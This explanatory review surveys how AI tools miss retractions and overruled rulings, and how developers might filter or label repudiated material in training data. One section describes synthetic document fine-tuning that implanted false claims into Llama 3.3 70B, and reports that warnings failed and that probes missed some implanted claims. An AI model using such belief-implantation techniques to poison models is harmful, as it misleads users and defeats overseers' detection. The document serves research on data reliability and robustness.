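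ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Claude did so for seven, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for six each, Perplexity for five and Microsoft Copilot for four. Three tools made specifically for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may rely on databases that their makers don't update often enough.

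An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong, but a tool could get the first two questions right by failing to find the retracted article. Even so, SciSpace cited the retracted article without a warning in its topic overviews for eight of the 15 articles, and Copilot, the best on this measure, did so for two. Repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct in about 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

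This design can reveal cases where a tool summarises a paper without a warning but then correctly answers that the journal had retracted it. The headline score combines all five questions, so it doesn't show how often this happened. With only 15 articles, small differences between tools also mean little.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) got better results from two chatbots without asking about retraction. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and flagged 46 retractions. Grok 3 used a retracted paper 69 times and flagged 32. DeepSeek-V3 used one retracted paper, didn't flag it, and invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

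ChatGPT's result is far above zero warnings in 6,510 reports, but the tests differ in several ways. Yao and colleagues asked the chatbots to identify a particular study, which encourages them to look at its publication record. ChatGPT supplied links in some answers, so it was probably searching the web. The researchers had also found the papers by searching PubMed, a database of medical research, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that found the same records would often have seen the word in the title.

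#### Famous and quiet retractions

To recognise a retraction, a search tool may depend on other people having discussed it. Tay compared two papers from 2020 in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. The retraction of one, a *Nature Communications* paper about mentorship, drew a lot of attention. The other was retracted quietly in June 2021, after a reader noticed errors in the analysis. Tay found no mention of the second retraction in other journal articles, only one blog post and a comment linking to it.

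AI2 Scholar QA, a tool that answers questions from research papers, described the criticism and retraction of the mentorship paper. But it summarised the paper whose retraction got less attention without mentioning that it had been retracted. Tay suspects that the tool had relied on what later papers said about the mentorship paper. Undermind, another research tool, missed the mentorship paper's retraction but reported the other one, apparently because only the other paper's record had "RETRACTED" in its title. The "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google, which search the wider web, identified both retractions.

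Tay also found that ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised an uploaded copy of the retracted paper without any warning, even when "RETRACTED" was stamped across the page. The stamp often had no effect unless the user asked directly whether the paper was retracted. o3 could search the web but didn't check the paper's status before summarising it.

Software could run the check instead of the model. Tay recommends that tools extract an uploaded paper's identifier and look it up in the free Retraction Watch database. The software could then add the warning to every citation of that paper. This would help with both famous retractions and little-known ones, provided that the database lists them.

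A tool that checks citations wouldn't help much when an answer doesn't name a paper. If someone asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity, a model can repeat the retracted claim from memory, and the tool has nothing to look up. Labenbacher and colleagues favour checks after the model has written its answer, partly because they believe developers can't remove retracted information from a trained model. Other researchers have tried to erase such claims, with mixed success.

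ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked it for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink that the journal had retracted in April 2017. When asked about immunology, it offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted that paper in 2024 for falsified data. These two anecdotes don't show how often this happens.

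*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would let developers measure the problem in AI systems that write about research:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without warning}}{\max(1, \text{all citations that support a claim})}$$

If an answer has 20 supporting citations and two are retracted papers with no warning, its score is 0.9. Citing a retracted paper doesn't lower the score if the answer discusses the retraction. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the literature might score about 0.998 without checking for them, so the score is only informative on topics with many retracted papers. A system that cites nothing gets a perfect 1, so evaluators would also need to measure whether the answers are useful.

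The table lists the models tested in each retraction study and the failures that could explain a missed warning. For tools that search, a "missing" notice is one that was in neither the training data nor the sources the tool found.

| Study | Models or tools | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, September 2024 | Missing, unlinked or unmentioned |
| Thelwall | Three open-weight models from 2025, no search | Mainly missing or unlinked |
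| Metze and colleagues, described by Retraction Watch | 21 chatbots, 2025 | Mainly missing or unlinked |
| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3, 2025 | Missing, unlinked or unmentioned |
| Labenbacher and colleagues | Nine free tools, mid-2025, including ChatGPT 5 | All three, but the direct question can reveal unmentioned notices |
| Tay | Research tools, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unmentioned in the stamped-paper test, otherwise often missing from the tool's sources |

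These models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The two failures from October 2026 suggest that the problem hasn't disappeared, but they can't show whether it has become less common.

### Overruled rulings

Looking up the status of a court ruling is harder because the notice that it was overruled may be inside a long opinion. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could find it there. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each an overruling decision and the case it overruled, and gave five models the full text of the overruling decisions, which had a median length of 17,607 words.

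They asked the model three questions about each pair. The first was open-ended, about which case or cases the decision had overruled. For the second, they named the overruled case and asked the model to confirm the relationship by answering "true", "false" or "unknown". For the third, they reversed the two cases and asked whether the older decision had overruled the newer one, which is impossible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

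| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when it only had to confirm an overruling, because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Zhang and colleagues consider this caution desirable in principle, but the answer was in the text each time. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown", but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings.

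A model that answered "false" every time would score 100% on the reversed question, so the high scores of Qwen3 and Flash-Lite are weak evidence that they understood the dates. GPT-5's scores are better evidence, because it confirmed most of the real overrulings and rejected all of the impossible ones.

In the open-ended task, some answers were chronologically impossible. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled *Miles v. Graham* (1925). So a model can reject most impossible sequences when the question presents them and still produce one in its own answer.

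Other mistakes were easier to understand. Sometimes a model named a case that the opinion discussed but did not overrule. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two earlier decisions, but the model named only one. A lawyer who relied on that answer could go on citing the other.

#### Why older cases were harder

The models did worse on older overrulings. GPT-5 correctly named the overruled case in 82.5% of pairs where the overruling came between 1954 and 2025, 53.9% for 1882–1953, and 35.3% for 1810–1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 74.7% to 72.3% and then 64.7%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5 got six of them right.

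Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training data dominated by modern legal writing, which leaves models less prepared for archaic terms and citation styles. Memory could also contribute, because lawyers and journalists write more about recent overrulings, so a model may be able to name the overruled case without finding it in the opinion. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models had the opinion in front of them and may also have read about the case in training.

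For the same reason, this test can't detect a missing notice. It mostly measures whether a model can read a notice it already has, and the cases are fairly easy because every overruling in the dataset is explicit.

#### Citators and partial repudiation

Lawyers usually check a decision with a *citator*, a service that lists the later cases citing it and records how each one treated it. The main American citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Their legal editors read the later cases and assign labels such as "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished" (the later court found the facts too different for the decision to apply). The services then use signals such as coloured flags to warn lawyers that a decision may no longer be good law.

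Citators can be used to check whether a ruling has been overruled, much as the Retraction Watch database can be used to check whether a paper has been retracted, but they contain errors. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2025) cites two comparisons, from 2000 and 2018, which found that citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. An AI tool that copied a citator's labels would copy those errors too.

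Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could assign the labels themselves. They used 239 citations from the 2018 comparison whose commercial labels a legal expert had corrected. They gave each model the paragraphs in which the later case discussed the earlier one and asked how the later court had treated it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with five broad categories, at 79.1%, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have been right about 65% of the time. With a more detailed set of labels, GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 67.7%. Some of the detailed labels, such as "criticized" and "questioned", are so close that confusing them may not matter much to a lawyer.

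Mistaking an invalidated precedent for a valid one is a serious error. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of the 30 citations showing that a court had invalidated the earlier decision. It also wrongly put four other citations in that category. Commercial services had mistakenly marked ten neutral citations in the test as negative, and the model recognised only five of them as neutral. Demir and Canbaz think their setup may partly explain this, since nearly all the available labels were negative.

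These errors would matter even more if a developer used a model to label a whole corpus of court opinions. At the same error rate, the model would mislabel about three in ten of the passages that report an invalidated decision, even with the relevant paragraphs in its prompt.

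## Removing repudiated documents before training

*Filtering* means removing documents or passages from a corpus before training. Developers already filter heavily to improve quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), one standard set of filters for web pages left only 13% of the data. To filter out repudiated material, a developer would get a list of repudiated items, find them in the corpus and decide how much of each document to delete. The developer would then look for copies and for other documents that repeat the repudiated claims. Each step can go wrong, and finding the documents that repeat the claims is the hardest.

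### Getting a list

The Retraction Watch database is the best list of retracted research papers. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) used the copy from 30 October 2026, which had 73,519 records. Some of these are expressions of concern, corrections or reinstatements. Excluding those records and grouping the rest by paper gave 62,735 retracted papers. A developer who didn't exclude those records would delete papers that journals had only corrected, and some that they had reinstated.

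The database also gives reasons for each retraction, using 111 codes according to Oppenlaender. A developer could use the codes to keep retracted papers whose findings may be sound. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the peS2o corpus, the reasons included errors or unreliable results for 27%, manipulated peer review or a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated manuscripts) for 22%, and plagiarism for 11%.

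The list misses "stealth" retractions, which publishers don't announce, as Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) point out in *Predicting retracted research*. Publishers also retract at very different rates. Oppenlaender found about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. That gap reflects both how much fraud each publisher received and how willing each was to act on it. ACM, a computing society and publisher, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", and 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident.

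Even a perfect list of retracted papers goes out of date as journals retract more. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers that were unretracted at the end of January 2024, and journals had retracted 4,323 of them by October 2026. Deleting every paper that cited retracted work would have missed 84% of these, because they cited none. It would also have removed many papers that journals had not retracted. Journals retracted papers that cited retracted work about nine times as often as other papers, but they retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references.

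For court rulings, the developer could use a citator, but would inherit its errors. For code, release notes list the functions that maintainers have removed, but not the thousands of tutorials that use them. There is no list of abandoned moral views, so the developer would need a set of keywords or a *classifier*, a model trained to sort text into categories.

### Matching the list to the corpus

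Matching is easiest when both sets of documents have identifiers, such as the DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to each paper. Mohasel Arjomandi used DOIs and PubMed numbers to look for the retracted papers in OpenCitations, an open database of citation links, and found 83.3% of them.

A plain-text corpus may not have identifiers, so Gracia had to match peS2o by title and year. To avoid false matches, he searched only for papers with a unique title of at least 30 characters. A filter built this way would miss retracted papers whose titles are short or shared with other papers.

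Matching by title could also delete the correction. Databases sometimes add a prefix such as "Notice of Retraction" to a retracted paper's title, so a matching program should ignore such prefixes. But the retraction notice itself often repeats the paper's title in its heading, so the program may treat the notice as another copy of the paper and delete both. Case names cause a similar problem, because "Plessy v. Ferguson" appears in the 1896 ruling and in the later opinions that reject it.

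### Deleting the document or only the passage

Most pipelines keep or delete whole documents. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web data, criticises this practice because it throws away good passages in otherwise noisy documents. Deleting partly repudiated documents causes the same problem. For example, an old manual page for `read_csv()` describes a few arguments that no longer work and many that do.

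Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens to stop models from acquiring dangerous capabilities. This gave a better trade-off than document filtering between removing those capabilities and keeping the rest. They still call filtering a "blunt instrument" because their classifier finds tokens related to a dangerous topic, including many that don't directly improve the capability.

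Deleting passages could also damage *Brown*. Without the passages that set out "separate but equal", the opinion would reject a doctrine it no longer described. A rule like the one in FLUX might even remove the whole opinion. FLUX cuts boilerplate lines from a page but drops the entire page if the cuts remove more than 5% of its tokens.

### Finding copies and derivatives

Developers already search for near-identical documents, because duplicates make training less effective. Kandpal and colleagues ran such a search across the whole Common Pile. A developer could use the same tool to find copies of a retracted paper. Ordinary deduplication alone keeps one copy of each document, and that copy might lack the "RETRACTED" stamp.

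Searching for the word "retracted" won't find all the copies either. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of the full texts on publishers' own websites were not identified as retracted. Preprints, which authors post before a journal publishes the paper, are even harder to screen. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains that earlier versions stay accessible even after the authors withdraw a preprint. There is also no central list of withdrawals. *Europe PMC in 2023* reports that staff at Europe PMC, a database of life-science literature, track them with a partly automated process.

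#### Wikipedia

Derivatives are documents that restate the repudiated claim in different words, so a search for near-identical text won't find them. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 English Wikipedia citations of retracted papers. They classed 71.6% as problematic because an editor had added the citation before the retraction, or afterwards without a warning in the text.

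By October 2024, editors had removed 54.9% of the problematic citations and added a warning to 12.2%. The other 32.9% had neither. The median time to a correction was 3.68 years overall and about five years in the health sciences. A copy of Wikipedia made a year after a retraction will therefore often still cite the paper as if it were valid.

These figures may slightly overstate the problem for training. Shi and colleagues didn't count warnings that appear only in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot adds them, though a model could still learn from those. But an editor who removes a citation may leave the sentence it supported in place. Editors removed citations more than four times as often as they added warnings, so most of the corrected articles may contain no trace of the retraction.

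#### Medical reviews

Some documents that draw on retracted work contain its results but have no sentence that a filter could delete. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They found 847 systematic reviews that had used data from those trials in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

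The combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 of the reviews whose conclusions changed had reached 157 guideline documents. Deleting the retracted trials from a training corpus would leave those conclusions in place. But deleting all 847 reviews would be a poor solution, because most of the recalculated results kept both their direction and significance. The reviewers could correct the estimates, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

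Claims also spread through papers that never cite the original. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) followed chains of up to six citations and found that indirect citations tend to make the retracted paper less visible. By the third or fourth link, a paper may contain nothing that a developer can match against the list of retracted papers.

#### Citations after retraction

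Researchers keep citing retracted papers, though less often. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second, when they still averaged about two citations each.

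Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

Fame has a mixed effect on how often a paper is cited after retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations after retraction. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) finds that citations increase more after retraction for papers with frequent news coverage than for papers with none, possibly because people cite the papers to criticise them.

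### A worked example

Suppose a journal retracts a paper claiming that a food supplement improves memory. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table counts the passages in a corpus that support the claim and those that reject it or report the retraction.

| Documents | Number | Supporting passages | Rejecting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Preprint versions | 2 | 20 | 0 |
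| News reports | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Citing papers that don't mention the retraction | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Citing papers that mention the retraction | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Retraction notice | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **62** | **100** | **5** |

The next table shows what remains after different kinds of filtering.

| Documents deleted | Supporting passages left | Rejecting passages left | Share that reject the claim |
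|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Original | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Original and notice | 90 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Original and preprints | 70 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Original, preprints and news reports | 50 | 5 | 9.1% |
| All 62 documents | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Deleting only the original leaves 90% of the supporting passages. If the filter deletes the notice too, the result is worse than no filtering, because the share of passages that reject the claim falls from 4.8% to 3.2%. A model that matched these frequencies would support the claim about 97% of the time, compared with 95% without filtering.

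Deleting all 62 documents removes the claim completely, but it also removes the five passages that correct it. The developer would also lose 53 citing papers, most of which may be about something else and mention the supplement only once.

The example treats all passages as equal and ignores context, such as dates, that a model could use. It may also overstate how often citing papers mention a retraction. About 6% do in the example, which is close to the measured 5.4%, but the measured figure covers only citations made after a retraction. Papers published earlier couldn't have mentioned it.

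### The case for filtering

Filtering is simple because the developer only has to delete the repudiated documents and train the model as usual, with no new loss function or special labels. Removing a few thousand retracted papers also discards little text compared with what quality filters already remove.

Removing a document also prevents the model from memorising and repeating it. Removal works best for obscure papers. In the example, 50 other papers repeated the claim, but many retracted papers have only a handful of citations. For these, the original and its copies may be nearly all the support for the claim. Deleting them often removes no corrections because, as Gracia found with peS2o, the corpus usually doesn't mention the retraction.

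Removing repudiated documents before training also means the developer doesn't have to erase their influence later, which is difficult partly because developers often can't identify all the bad data once training is over. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was more effective in larger models and withstood fine-tuning intended to undo it. But they were removing a whole area of knowledge, whereas a developer who filters out a fraudulent drug trial still wants the model to know about the drug.

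Models may cope with bad data even if nobody removes it, but this probably doesn't extend to retracted papers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* calls pretraining "surprisingly resilient" after tests with loosely filtered web text. Retracted papers, however, are usually well written and state a consistent claim, and in Krestnikov's experiments, training didn't correct errors when the errors were consistent.

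Filtering also leaves the model unprepared when a user uploads the retracted paper or a search tool retrieves it. A model trained on neither the paper nor its retraction notice has no basis for treating the paper as unreliable. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which document filtering failed against attacks that supplied the missing information in the prompt.

### When bad data helped

Removing bad text can also make it harder for a model to recognise that kind of text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of each version's training data.

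The models trained with more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxic text. Li and colleagues also trained probes to separate toxic from harmless statements. On average, the probes were slightly more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than for the one trained only on C4.

They then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by *steering*, which finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the numbers away from it while the model writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to prompts from one test set, on a scale from 0 to 100.

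| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though only slightly after prompting or fine-tuning.

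Li and colleagues think this happens because a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In a very small artificial model, they found that a rare pattern overlapped less with others as they added more examples of it.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up around 10% of the training data. It rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Strong steering also raised loss on ordinary web text, and did so more for the 4chan-trained model (from 2.62 to 3.23) than for the clean model (from 2.60 to 2.88). Li and colleagues say that 10% may be specific to the small models they tested, so developers should find the right proportion by experiment.

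These toxicity results apply to repudiated text only by analogy. A reader can usually recognise abuse from the words alone, so more examples give a model more practice at recognising it. But a fraudulent trial can look exactly like an honest one, and seeing a hundred fraudulent trials without their retraction notices wouldn't teach a model which ones journals had retracted. The analogy seems closer for abandoned moral views, since an argument for slavery is recognisable from its content. However, the experiment didn't measure whether a model could describe a view accurately without endorsing it.

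### What audits of existing filters found

Two audits looked at what developers lose when they filter harmful text. None of the filters were designed for repudiated material, but a developer who wanted to remove abandoned moral views would probably start with similar tools.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Two filters used word lists, three used toxicity classifiers and two selected for quality. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed at most 4.2% of the mentions of any group, but each had its greatest effect on a group of women. For example, a list of mostly sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

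Keywords are a poor way to find repudiated views. "Slave" was among the five most frequent matches for another list, of hateful terms. A filter that deletes sentences containing that word would remove text from Calhoun's defence of slavery, but also from the memoirs of people who escaped it and the histories that explain why it was wrong.

The quality filters removed much more text, but they weren't good at finding harmful content. One removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Such a filter probably wouldn't catch retracted papers either, because they tend to look like high-quality text.

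The second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters with human judgement. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the filters' error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Two students are also too few to represent how people in general would judge these sentences.

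The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint and 16 because they were first-person testimony. Stranisci and colleagues also found that the filters affected some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

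The filters also missed harmful text. All four passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classified as toxic content or harmful portrayals of groups.

Outsiders can rarely run this kind of audit on a real training corpus. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers hadn't released the code needed to reproduce their filtering. So if a model's answers don't reflect a retraction, researchers often can't check whether a filter removed the notice or it was never collected.

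## Labelling documents as repudiated

A developer can label repudiated documents as such instead of deleting them. This is a form of *annotation*, which means adding information about a document's status, source or date. Gracia proposes a field in each document's record that links to its correction or retraction notice. Much of this information is already public. For example, the EU's legal database links acts to their corrections, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists retractions.

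Labelling would avoid the main problems with filtering. The corpus would still contain *Plessy* for the law student, and news of its rejection would appear in the same document as the ruling, rather than in a separate notice that the developer might not collect.

Models can use labels in a prompt, as most did in Gracia's side-by-side test. But a label in the training data is not in the prompt when a user asks a question, and Gracia didn't measure what effect it has then.

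### What the label has to change

In the earlier example, 80 documents state an old legal rule and 20 state the new one. Suppose each of the 80 now begins with the word "overruled" and each of the 20 with "current". A model trained on this corpus may learn to predict a document's label, and to continue "overruled" with the old rule and "current" with the new one. Neither ability helps a user who asks about the law without mentioning a label.

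*Steerable by Design* (2026) has a formula for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit, and the same formula works for a mixture of valid and repudiated text. If $s$ is the status of a document, a model that can't see the status predicts the next token like this:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_{s} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, s)\; p(s \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The formula multiplies the next token's probability under each status by the probability that the text has that status, then adds the results. In the example, the old rule has probability 1 after "overruled" and 0 after "current". If a question gives no hint of its status, the model can only rely on the proportions in the corpus, where 80% of the documents are overruled. The old rule's probability is then $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, the same as without labels.

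A developer could add the label "current" to every user's prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, such signals reach the model through a separate channel that text in the prompt can't alter. Without that separate channel, a few Reddit-like sentences might make the model write like Reddit, and a question phrased like a 1920s legal brief might lead it to answer with the old rule.

But adding "current" works only if the model applies the label beyond the documents that carried it, because someone who asks for legal advice isn't asking the model to continue a court opinion. For labelling to work, the model must also learn from text marked "overruled" that courts once applied the rule, without treating the rule as law.

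### Implanting false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply models believe false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether warnings in training data have this effect. They implanted the claims by *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which means fine-tuning a model on documents that another model wrote to support them.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model planned, wrote and revised documents that fitted the description, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

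They tested 24 false claims in four categories.

| Category | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

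A retracted finding is probably most like the subtle claims, since it was plausible enough for a journal to publish.

*Belief depth* is their term for how closely an implanted claim behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. They measured it with three kinds of test:

- *Generality* tests check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
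- *Robustness* tests check whether the claim survives scrutiny. In one, they told the model that its recent training included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
- *Internal representation* tests use probes to check whether the network represents the claim in the way it represents true statements.

Apart from the egregious claims, the false claims mostly passed the generality and robustness tests. The models used them in related tasks and usually defended them in debate, and more time to reason made almost no difference. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff claims. By comparison, models that only had the claim in their prompt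 often used it but gave it up when challenged.

The documents' apparent credibility hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody, and found no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, which fits the earlier finding that models favour formal text.

### Warnings that didn't work

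In further experiments, reported in an appendix, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document. In the short version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In the longer version, they also summarised the false story and listed its untrue parts.

The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous warning, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Warnings in training conversations also did no better, whether they appeared in the user's question or the assistant's answer.

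When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and identified the documents as false. So either the models don't use this ability during training, or they use it and learn the claims anyway.

This is less surprising given how training works. When a document about cakes gives the temperature as "450°F" after a warning, training on it still makes those tokens more likely. The model could learn to produce them only after warnings, or it could learn that cakes bake at 450°F. Both reduce the loss on the document, so the loss alone does little to favour the first.

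The study also shows how a model can learn to associate a prefix with a topic without changing what it believes. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put a short marker before each synthetic document and left the marker out of the loss. The model then brought up the implanted claim less often in unrelated conversations, but still treated the claim as true when the topic came up.

Slocum and colleagues did find one approach that prevented belief. They fine-tuned the model on conversations whose system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained the false claims, described them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model did not believe claims in any category. Similar instructions in documents prevented belief in egregious claims but were only partly effective for the rest. The researchers think training on the conversations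 changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers. If so, a developer might do better to present an old ruling as something to imitate than to put a warning on it, but the researchers didn't test this with real repudiated text.

These experiments probably make warnings look weaker than they would be for an ordinary retracted paper. Models usually adopted a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents. Most retracted papers have far less support than that in a corpus, though an overruled doctrine might have as much. The synthetic documents also all agreed with each other, whereas a real corpus may contain articles that dispute the claim.

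A developer who tests a label only by asking the model whether a retracted claim is true could wrongly conclude that the label worked, because the claim might still affect other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and tested them with direct questions and with a game in which their factual answers affected a choice of cards. False claims still influenced choices in the game even when the models answered direct questions about them correctly.

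### Tags that models learned to distrust

The idea of teaching a model which labels to trust comes from an earlier study, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023). It used random six-character strings as labels. The strings meant nothing at the start, so the model had to learn from the data which one to trust.

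They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The stage 1 training data contained short definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. It also contained separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag matched these answers, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched the answers. For example, one might identify an alias as Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in Britain.

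In stage 2, the researchers gave the model definitions of new aliases with the same two tags but no questions and answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered according to the definitions more often when they had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to use the two kinds of definition differently even though its training loss was almost identical for both, which is what a repudiation label would have to achieve.

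But the model also absorbed some of the unreliable definitions, even though doing so could make it worse at answering its training questions. In stage 1, it did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model associated the alias with the name simply because they appeared together. By the same reasoning, a model might still link vaccines with autism after learning from a perfectly labelled copy of the Wakefield paper.

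#### When the tags worked

The effect depended on how well the tags predicted reliability. When half of the definitions with each tag matched the answers, the tag made no difference. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, learning more from false definitions tagged reliable than from true definitions tagged unreliable. If repudiation labels work the same way, a model may treat a retracted paper as reliable because someone forgot to label it, even when other documents contradict it.

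The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The researchers also found it in three other model families, including Llama 2.

The tag's effect also depended on word order. The tag worked when the name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the alias came after the name, the model learned little and the tag had no effect. This fits the known finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A tag placed after both the alias and the name had no effect on direct questions about names and a weaker effect on other questions.

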